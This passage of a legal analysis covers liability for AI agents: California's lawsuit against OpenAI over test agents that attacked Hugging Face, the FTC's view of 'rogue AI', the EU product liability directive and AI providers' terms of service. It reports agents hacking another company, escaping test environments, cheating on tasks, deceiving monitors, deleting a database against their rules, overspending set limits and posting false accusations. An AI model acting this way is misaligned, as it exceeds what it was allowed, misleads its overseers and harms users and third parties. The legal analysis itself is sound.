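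Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI intended the attack. That is an advantage over federal hacking law, which requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, as Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing. California's newer AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's answer that although OpenAI's technology may be new, the laws against harming and deceiving the public are not.

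### How AB 316 could affect the case

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but neither the title page nor the introduction mentions AB 316. The state did not need to plead AB 316 at the start, because the law limits what a defendant can argue and would normally come up only when OpenAI responds.

OpenAI might argue that AB 316 does not apply because the statute covers AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff". The plaintiff here is the People of the State of California, but the agents attacked Hugging Face. The state would answer that a public nuisance, by definition, harms the public. The deception claim is less likely to involve AB 316, because it concerns what OpenAI told people about its safeguards.

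Bonta seems to expect a dispute about foreseeability. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before July.

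Those warnings are useful evidence because a company can hardly claim surprise at a danger it has publicly described. But companies may publish less about their models' failures if attorneys general quote what they publish in lawsuits. The deception claim gives companies a reason to disclose failures, because a company that hides them while advertising its safeguards risks a penalty.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. If rivals have the same problem, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than they were, as it did successfully in *Walters*. But a problem every lab has identified is also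 foreseeable, and the comparison does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### An attack with no user

No consumer gave these agents a task. OpenAI chose the models, designed the tests and ran the agents, so it cannot blame a user for a vague instruction or a careless permission. The court in San Francisco will therefore not have to decide how to divide a loss between a provider and a user. In the review example, by contrast, the provider would point out that the homeowner asked for the refund and connected her account.

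The experimental models also differed from the ones consumers use. Bonta alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments. A court finding that the testing was reckless would therefore not establish that Dots are unsafe. The case will probably reveal little about approval screens or spending limits, because the experiments did not involve shopping.

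A ruling on foreseeability could still help people harmed by consumer agents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive or deceptive steps to complete a task. If he proves it, a builder suing OpenAI could argue that the company should have expected an agent to go too far when a refund request failed. A builder suing another provider would need evidence of what that provider knew about its own model, though Pusateri's remark about every major lab might serve as initial evidence.

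A ruling on the safety claims would be easier to apply elsewhere. If a provider promises that its product will ask before every purchase, a court can compare that promise with what the product does. If the provider's engineers know that the check often fails, the promise may be deceptive even if a particular user was careless. But if OpenAI settles, as the defendants did in *Garcia*, the court may not rule on any of this.

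### The FTC chairman and the tool that does as it is told

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also rejects talk of rogue AI. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He argued that people do not treat a tool as the problem when it carries out an instruction. He said that where AI companies had claimed to lose control of a system, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

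Ferguson's description of the evidence conflicts with California's. Boone quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI developed models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive their monitors. Brinsa says the agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules but stayed within its access permissions.

Both men could be partly right, because an agent can pursue its goal while ignoring the limits set on it. The audit trail would show that the ticket buyer's agent bought two concert tickets, as he asked, but spent $1,900 instead of the $400 he specified.

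The difference matters more for a consumer agent than for a test. OpenAI gave the test agents their instructions, so it is the obvious defendant on either account. A consumer agent gets its instructions from the user, so Ferguson's reasoning that an agent only does what it is told could make the user responsible. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool had a similar effect. Bonta's account could make the provider responsible instead, because the user cannot make the software more obedient.

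Ferguson sees no need for new laws yet. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. The agency is reportedly looking at safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* adds that it plans to take testimony from executives. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and which limits the software enforced. But Brinsa points out that no court or statute has adopted Ferguson's view.

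### The Rytr case

Ferguson was more protective of AI companies two years earlier. In September 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could, among other things, generate consumer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to what the customer had typed. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented along with his colleague Melissa Holyoak.

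Ferguson argued that the FTC had to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that the mere possibility of misuse was not enough. In his view, the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after Ferguson became chairman.

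Zweifel-Keegan presents the Austin remarks as part of a shift in Washington after the Hugging Face attack. Brinsa finds them consistent with the dissent, noting that on the same day in 2024 Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, a company accused of exaggerating what its AI could do. Brinsa's reading seems right, because the harm feared in *Rytr* depended on a customer deciding to publish a fake review, while the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on any customer's decision.

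The review example falls between the two. The agent could write a false review, as Rytr's tool could, but the homeowner did not mean to deceive anyone and never saw the text. A provider could cite Ferguson's dissent if a customer used its agent to flood a rival's page with fake reviews. The dissent would help the provider little if the agent invented and posted the falsehood by itself, because there would be no dishonest customer to blame.

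### Suing on behalf of scattered victims

Suppose an agent overcharges 50,000 Californians by $60 each, for a total of $3 million. Few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $60, but the attorney general can sue once over the whole practice. A provider that expects such a suit has a reason to fix the fault even if few customers would sue on their own.

Private claimants also get less from the Unfair Competition Law than the state does. Since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property, and they can seek restitution but not damages or penalties. The ticket buyer could show such a loss, but restitution from the provider would probably be limited to money the provider got from him, such as a cut of the sale. Most of the $1,900 went to the ticket seller.

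Public enforcement would help the builder less. An attorney general is unlikely to take up one false review, and a penalty paid to the state would not compensate him for his two lost orders. He might benefit indirectly if the state forced the provider to hold back accusations of crime, or if the state's investigation uncovered documents he could use in his own suit.

Others besides Bonta are pursuing OpenAI over the attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that have asked the company for information. A public interest law nonprofit sued in a California court before the state did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

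But public enforcers choose their cases, and their priorities change with elections. Rytr's order lasted little more than a year. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced AI, to give companies more reason to prevent attacks. Their proposal would cover the models' users as well as their makers.

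## The EU's new product liability law and its withdrawn AI liability proposal

US courts are still deciding whether an AI app is a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers of defective software strictly liable when the defect injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies from 9 December 2026. In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, also proposed a directive on AI harms of every kind, but withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawn proposal would have been more useful to the builder and the ticket buyer, because the product directive covers almost none of their losses.

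### Which agents the directive covers

The new directive requires the EU's 27 member states to pass national laws that implement it, and these can be stricter or weaker only where the directive allows. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products launched after 9 December and kept the 1985 rules only for those launched before that day, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

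Dots reached the EU a week before the new rules start. The 1985 directive still governs products already on the market by then, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. But a substantial modification makes a product count as new, even if the change comes from an update or from an AI system's continued learning. Unless product safety rules set another test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also raises the risk or creates a new hazard. An update that let Dots buy things with fewer approvals might bring them under the new directive.

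The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, but not information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against a newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An agent provider could rely on the same rule if a user followed the agent's bad advice, but the rule fits less well when the software itself does the damage.

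The directive does not cover free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who contribute code to a project like OpenClaw would not be liable. The exemption ends if a supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A start-up that builds free code into a commercial agent is liable for defects in that code, even though the people who wrote it are not.

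Someone who runs an agent at home is not liable under the directive either, because private use is not a commercial activity. In the MJ Rathbun case, that would leave only the developers of the models as potentially liable, but the directive does not cover the kind of loss Shambaugh suffered.

Of the kinds of damage the directive covers, lost files are probably the one a consumer agent is most likely to cause. For example, a woman in France might tell her agent to free up space in her online storage, and it might delete the only copies of her family photographs.

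### Who has to pay

She can sue the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name or trademark. A bank that put its brand on a start-up's agent would be liable as if it had built the agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article for companies that sell agents, draws the same conclusion.

If the agent runs on another firm's model, the model is a component. The agent provider is liable for a defective component that it chose to include, so it cannot defeat an injured person's claim by blaming the model. The injured person can also sue the model developer if the model was defective and made the agent defective. When both companies are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. The model developer has a defence if the defect resulted from the agent's design or from instructions the agent provider gave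 the developer.

Small companies are not exempt from the directive. They can ask a larger manufacturer that uses their software to promise not to reclaim its losses from them, but that promise does not bind the injured person. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that for small firms that build software, the directive matters more than the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. He has a personal interest, since he builds his own tools with an AI coding agent and plans to test his first app for other people.

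Many providers are based outside the EU, in which case a claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue a company that stores and dispatches the product. These rules fit physical goods better than cloud agents, which are not stored in warehouses. If she cannot identify anyone in the EU who is liable, a distributor has to pay unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month. An app store could be liable in the same way if it supplies the agent itself, or if an average consumer would think it did.

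### How safe an agent has to be

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike many US states, the directive does not require the claimant to identify a feasible safer design. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

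The European Union treats unexpected behaviour much as California does in AB 316. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop such behaviour remains liable for harm it causes. Warnings help the manufacturer less than they do in the United States, because they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The Frenchwoman could argue that tapping "approve" by reflex on a screen full of file names is a similar lapse.

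Courts normally judge a product by what people could expect when it went on sale. If the manufacturer can still send updates, the product remains under its control, and the court also considers what people could expect when that control ends. A provider that runs its agent in the cloud may keep control for as long as anyone uses it. An older product is not defective just because a better one exists. If a rival introduced a 30-day recycle bin for deleted files, the woman could not win just by pointing to it, but she could argue that it had changed what people expect.

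The test is whether a product is safe, which the preamble distinguishes from whether it is fit for use. Few people would call an agent unsafe because it booked a hotel in the wrong town, and the ticket buyer's agent has the same kind of fault. Deleting irreplaceable files looks more like a safety problem because the directive lists lost data as a type of damage.

### Getting the evidence

Under the directive, the woman has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. She might present her instruction, the empty album and the agent's list of completed tasks, then ask for the agent's full logs and test results. The provider may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require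 it to explain them clearly. To protect trade secrets, the court can limit who sees the documents. The provider can also ask for evidence from her.

These orders cover only evidence the defendant has, so they would achieve little against the encrypted version of Muse that Meta plans. The Frenchwoman could still read her own records because she would hold the key. But a stranger injured by someone else's agent would need that user's records, and the directive leaves it to national law whether people outside the lawsuit must disclose evidence.

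If a provider withholds evidence after such an order, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The European Union's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent emptying a family album when asked to remove duplicates might also be an obvious malfunction, but the case is less clear if the user asked it only to free up space.

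If EU or national law requires a product to keep logs, missing logs can count as a broken safety rule, so they help a claimant more than they would in the United States.

If she proves a defect and suffers the kind of damage that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. A further presumption applies if the product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. She then needs to show only that a defect, or its role in causing the damage, is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that she selected the album herself.

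### Defences and contract terms

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update in March caused the agent to start deleting albums, the provider could not avoid liability by showing that the product had worked properly in January.

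The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What its own engineers knew does not matter. Providers could hardly use this defence for an agent that misreads an instruction or invents a fact, because those failures are well known. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

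An outsider's wrongdoing does not reduce the compensation. If hidden text on a web page caused the agent to delete the photographs, and its vulnerability to such text made it less safe than people are entitled to expect, the provider would owe the full amount. The court can reduce that amount if the woman's own carelessness contributed to the loss, for example if she had failed to install an update. A provider might also argue that she was careless not to keep a backup.

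No contract term can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, and member states cannot cap the amount. The woman generally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to emerge. A provider can still use its terms to restrict claims outside the directive, subject to the EU's law on unfair contract terms.

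### The losses that count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for these types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes.

The exception for data is wider than the one for property. A laptop used for both work and family life is covered, but a folder of photographs is not if the owner also uses it for her business. Losing data does not always cause a financial loss. If the Frenchwoman could download the pictures again for free, the provider would owe her nothing for restoring them. If she paid a specialist €600 to recover them, she could claim the €600. National law would determine whether she could also claim for her distress. There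 is no longer a minimum loss, whereas under the old rules, as Januschewsky notes, claimants had to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

The directive covers every financial loss that results from one of the listed types of damage, but the EU expressly rules out claims based only on pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

That rules out a claim by the ticket buyer against the provider under the directive, because his agent bought tickets he did not want but destroyed nothing. Coyle reaches the same conclusion about money lost solely through a payment error. The distinction can seem arbitrary, because the buyer could have claimed the value of tickets he already owned if the agent had corrupted their only digital copy and the seller had refused to replace them.

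The new directive also does not cover the builder's damaged reputation or his two cancelled orders. If he trades through a company, the company cannot sue under it. He might have a claim if the false accusation caused a diagnosed psychological illness. He could then seek the cost of therapy and any income he lost because he was too ill to work, but not the value of the two orders, which he lost because customers believed the review. The provider would also argue that the review's text was information and that the agent was not unsafe. No court has yet decided how the directive applies to a case like his.

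### What the withdrawn proposal would have added

The *AI Liability Directive*, which the European Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 alongside the product directive, concerned claims based on fault. It would have applied to any damage for which national law allows compensation, and companies as well as individuals could have used it. Its purpose was to make it easier to connect fault with harm, without creating a new right to sue or changing what counts as fault.

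In a negligence claim, AI adds a step between the defendant's carelessness and the victim's loss. The builder might allege that the provider tested its agent badly, that the agent therefore made up a criminal conviction for him, and that his customers cancelled because they read about it. The customers can testify about why they cancelled, but he would struggle to prove that better testing would have prevented that particular false claim.

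The proposal would have let a court presume the link between the carelessness and the AI's output if three conditions were met. The claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, and the claimant had to prove that the output caused the damage. To illustrate the second condition, the Commission said that letting an AI system operate outside its permitted area would probably influence its output, whereas failing to file a document with a regulator probably would not.

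A court could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit began, and presumed a breach of duty if a defendant disobeyed. But these orders would have covered only high-risk AI systems, a category in the AI Act that includes software for recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that writes emails and shops for a private user would probably not have qualified. The court could still have presumed causation, but only if it found that the link would be excessively difficult for the builder to prove.

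The Commission's proposal was more lenient towards private users than towards companies. Someone who started an AI system and used it for its intended purpose would not have faced the presumption. It would have applied if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or if they had been required and able to set its operating conditions and had failed to do so. The homeowner would probably have avoided the presumption unless she had ignored an instruction to keep approval switched on for public posts. MJ Rathbun's operator would have been more likely to face it, having told the agent to reply without asking.

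The builder would still have had to prove that the provider was careless, which is likely to be the hardest part of his case. The proposal would have helped the ticket buyer even less, because it did not apply to contract claims and many countries restrict compensation for purely financial losses in tort.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission had chosen a modest proposal because the 233 responses to its consultation were divided on strict liability. Citizens, consumer groups and universities strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission planned to review the question five years after the new rules took effect.

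Work on the proposal stopped while the EU finished the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In July 2024 the Commission circulated an updated text. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, worried that it overlapped with the product directive but thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify continuing (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). On 21 January 2025 he announced a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026, and a six-week consultation opened on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal (Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025)).

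The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal was that there was "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* adds that the technology industry had been pressing for simpler regulation. The announcement followed a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's approach to AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

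According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, critics called the decision a "strategic mistake", while people in the industry said it could simplify a patchwork of rules. Parliament was also divided. In May 2025 its consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and urged the legal affairs committee to recommend rejecting it. The formal withdrawal followed in October 2025.

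The objection that the withdrawn AI liability proposal overlapped with the product liability directive is weak for consumer agents, because the directive doesn't cover defamation or unwanted purchases, which are among the harms these agents are most likely to cause.

### Proposals for strict liability

Two studies for the European Parliament recommended going further than the Commission had. The first, from Parliament's research service in September 2024, proposed extending the AI liability directive to general-purpose AI, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports. It also favoured turning the directive into a regulation on software liability, which would have applied directly in every member state and so produced more uniform rules.

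The second study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), appeared in July 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal. It recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Bertolini considers neither the product directive nor the withdrawn proposal adequate for such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that he thought the withdrawal would lead to different rules in different countries, but considered the original proposal worse than no legislation.

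If a single operator were responsible, victims would not have to work out whether the agent provider or the model developer was at fault. But Bertolini's plan would not help the builder if consumer agents are not high-risk. The research service's plan might cover him more easily, because consumer agents generally run on general-purpose models.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not proposed a replacement. Interest in one revived after the attack on Hugging Face. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen,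 the Commission's head of technology policy, had also repeatedly said the AI Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But the Act's safety requirements do not compensate people harmed by AI systems, as the Commission noted when it proposed the AI liability rules in 2022.

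On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed another consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė says it covers manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The law might eventually affect how an agent's approval screen looks, but she mentions no rules on compensation for an agent's mistakes.

### National law on false posts and unwanted purchases

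The builder and the ticket buyer therefore have to rely on national laws, which differ. With a false review, it can be difficult even to determine which country's law applies. The EU normally applies the law of the place where the damage occurs, but it excludes defamation from that rule, so each country decides for itself which law to apply.

In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code covers careless or deliberate harm to someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar rights. IBF Solutions explains that this section applies alongside strict product liability. It generally does not cover purely financial loss. The builder could instead use section 824, which makes people liable for spreading a false statement of fact that endangers another person's livelihood if they knew or should have known it was false. The parties would dispute whether the homeowner or the provider spread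 the statement, and how careful each had been. To get the review taken down, the builder could seek a court order without proving fault, as the publishers did in Munich.

A French builder would sue under a press law from 1881. Courts applying it presume that whoever made a defamatory accusation acted in bad faith, so the defendant has to justify the accusation. But the builder would have to sue within three months of publication, and might use up much of that time finding out that software wrote the review.

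The ticket buyer's main claim against the provider is for breach of contract. Under section 280 of the German Civil Code, he would have to prove that the provider broke its obligations and that this cost him money. The provider would then have to show that it was not at fault, which would help the buyer considerably because he cannot inspect the software. A French court might ask whether the provider had promised a result or only reasonable efforts. A provider that lets users set a firm spending limit seems closer to promising a result than one that only offers to look for cheap tickets. The buyer's separate claim against the bank depends on EU payment rules.

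The product directive also depends on national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. Austria will almost certainly be late. Januschewsky reports that its draft law was open for comment until 12 November and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

Someone in Austria cannot sue a private company directly under a directive that the country has not put into law. Judges must interpret existing statutes in line with the directive as far as they can, but Austria's current product liability act defines a product as a physical thing, and that definition is hard to apply to an agent running in the cloud. If a newly released agent deleted an Austrian user's photographs in January and parliament had still not passed the law, the user might have to seek compensation from the Austrian state for its delay.

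## What terms of service can and cannot disclaim

In both Europe and the United States, the ticket buyer's main claim is for breach of a contract that the agent provider wrote. Such contracts usually make the user responsible for what the agent does and limit what the provider owes if the agent goes wrong, but courts will not enforce every clause.

### Who is responsible for the agent

Under the section on Dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access and instructions to give these agents and are "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must set clear limits and review the agents' actions and messages, as far as the task and its possible consequences require. They are also responsible for purchases and must promptly raise any error with their bank or payment provider.

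The ticket buyer did set a clear limit. Sending him to his bank does not help much, because US payment rules probably leave the loss with him. The homeowner is in a worse position, since she reviewed nothing. She may also have broken another rule, because the agent posted its review under her name and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, forbid users to present AI output as human-written.

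Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect in the US on 8 October 2025, make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the software does on their behalf. They warn that actions may not "operate as you intended" and that users should not rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. A user can check a draft letter before sending it, but if an agent buys non-refundable tickets, the user can check the purchase only after the money is spent.

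Other companies use similar wording. The terms for Google's *Gemini Enterprise*, a business product, make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and everything they do. That demand is more reasonable for a company with an IT department than for a private user. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that MJ Rathbun's operator used, once described agents as responsible for their own posts. *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* reports that its terms now make users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions.

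### Warranties, caps and indemnities

When a shop sells a kettle, US law normally implies a warranty, or promise, that the kettle will boil water. OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim implied warranties and offer their services "as is". The ticket buyer therefore has to identify a promise that the provider broke, such as a description of a setting as a firm spending limit. Showing that the agent made a mistake is not enough.

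If he succeeds, a cap limits what he can recover. Some terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, including damages it must pay to outsiders. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland is more favorable to users than the American one.

| Terms | Most the company owes a user | Who indemnifies the company | Where disputes go |
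|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | 12 months' fees for the service concerned, or $100 if that is more | Businesses and organisations only | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims court is allowed |
| Anthropic, US | Six months' fees, or $100 if that is more | Every user | State or federal court in San Francisco |
| Anthropic, EEA and Switzerland | Six months' fees, or €100 if that is more, with exceptions | No general indemnity | Irish courts or the consumer's local courts |

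Google's general terms cap its liability at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service. ConductAtlas' *Business User Indemnification* explains that only business users and organisations have to indemnify Google.

The US terms also exclude liability for some categories of loss. OpenAI's exclude indirect and consequential losses, including lost data. If an agent booked a photographer into a hotel in the wrong town, the cost of the room would be a direct loss, but the fee she lost by missing the wedding would probably be consequential. Anthropic's terms exclude direct losses too, so the liability cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion.

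### The ticket example under OpenAI's cap

Suppose the ticket buyer has paid OpenAI $20 a month for the past year and proves that OpenAI broke its contract with him. His agent overspent by $1,500, but the cap is $240, so he bears the other $1,260. If the tickets were useless to him and he lost the full $1,900, he bears $1,660. If he had subscribed only two months earlier, he would have paid $40 in fees and the cap would be $100.

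OpenAI could argue for the $100 figure even against the long-standing subscriber. The cap depends on what he paid for "the service that gave rise to the claim", and OpenAI might say that service is Dots rather than ChatGPT as a whole. Dots became available on the $20 plan only on 2 December 2026. A court would probably interpret any ambiguity against OpenAI because it wrote the terms.

A cap also reduces how much a provider saves by preventing harm. In the invented figures used earlier, overspending cost an average of 15 cents a purchase, and a check that would stop nearly all of it cost 2 cents. With a cap of $240, a provider without the check would expect to pay 2.4 cents a purchase, so the check would barely be worthwhile. With a cap of $100, it would expect to pay 1 cent and would save money by leaving the check out. These figures assume that every affected user files a claim, which is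 unlikely for sums this small.

### Arbitration and small claims

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge, and courts seldom overturn the decision. OpenAI's terms also rule out jury trials and class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many.

For the ticket buyer alone, this may not matter much. OpenAI's terms let him go to small claims court, and California's small claims courts accept claims by individuals of up to $12,500 without lawyers, though the liability cap in OpenAI's terms would still apply.

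The ban on class actions matters more when the same fault costs thousands of people $60 each. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. California's courts had often refused to enforce class action bans in such cases, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule.

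Lawyers responded by filing thousands of separate arbitrations at once. In 2020 a judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of its couriers, which exposed it to millions of dollars in fees. OpenAI's terms reduce that exposure. If 25 or more people with similar claims and the same lawyers file within 90 days, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, with one set of fees per batch.

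In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's rules for mass arbitration, partly because rulings in a few test cases could bind people who took no part in them. OpenAI's arbitration rules seem less open to that objection, because each claimant belongs to the batch the arbitrator decides.

Anthropic's US terms contain no arbitration clause, so its users could try to bring a class action. The terms' liability cap would limit what each of them recovered.

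### Strangers to the contract

The builder is not a party to the homeowner's contract, so neither the cap nor her promise to be responsible for the agent defeats his claim. Similarly, a car hire company can make its customer promise to pay for any accident, but a pedestrian can still sue the company for hiring out a car with bad brakes.

The builder's position is less clear if he has his own ChatGPT account, as many tradesmen do for writing quotes. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services", even one that arose before he signed up. OpenAI could argue that this includes a libel written by somebody else's agent.

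In 2024, a man sued Disney after his wife died of an allergic reaction to a meal at one of its Florida resorts. Disney argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but dropped the argument after a public outcry. Some courts have refused to read such clauses so broadly. In *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020), the Ninth Circuit would not apply a mobile phone customer's arbitration clause to his dispute with a satellite television company that later became affiliated with his phone company.

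Even then, OpenAI's cap would probably not apply to the builder, because it limits liability "under these terms" and his claim is for libel. Anthropic's US cap covers anything "in any way related to the services", so it would be more likely to limit a similar claim by a builder who used Claude.

### Clauses that US courts may refuse to enforce

California law governs the US terms of both companies. California courts can refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable. They ask whether the weaker party had no real choice or was taken by surprise, and whether the clause is unreasonably harsh. The claimant must show some degree of each, but needs less evidence of lack of choice or surprise if the clause is very harsh.

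A user who has to accept the terms or go without the product can show a lack of choice, but harshness is harder to prove. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), YouTube had deleted a woman's videos and restored them without the comments and view counts. A California appeals court upheld the clause that limited YouTube's liability. The ticket buyer could answer that an agent with a saved card, unlike a video site, can spend its user's money and cost them many times the annual fee in a few seconds. Judges may still hesitate to make a $20 service insure every purchase.

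Serious fault is a better ground for challenging a liability cap. A nineteenth-century California statute prevents people from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court considered the case of a disabled girl who drowned at a city swimming camp after her mother had signed a release. It held that the release could not protect the city from a claim of gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the court added that the statute also prevents parties from limiting damages for wilful injury, though not for an ordinary breach of contract.

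So if the agent simply malfunctioned, the ticket buyer can recover no more than the cap. He has a better chance of recovering more if the provider's records show that its engineers knew the spending limit often failed and the company advertised the limit anyway. Google's terms expressly do not cap liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their US liability as far as the law permits, so a reader has to know the law to find the exceptions.

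Courts are also reluctant to limit damages for physical injury. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a clause that limits damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. Suppose an agent ignores a user's peanut allergy and orders a meal that puts her in the hospital. A $240 cap on damages for her medical bills would be much easier to challenge than a $240 cap on damages for wasted tickets, although the provider could argue that the rule doesn't apply because an agent is a service, not goods. The AI LEAD Act would void unreasonable limits on liability for any kind of harm from AI, but Congress has not passed it.

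### Unfair terms in the EU

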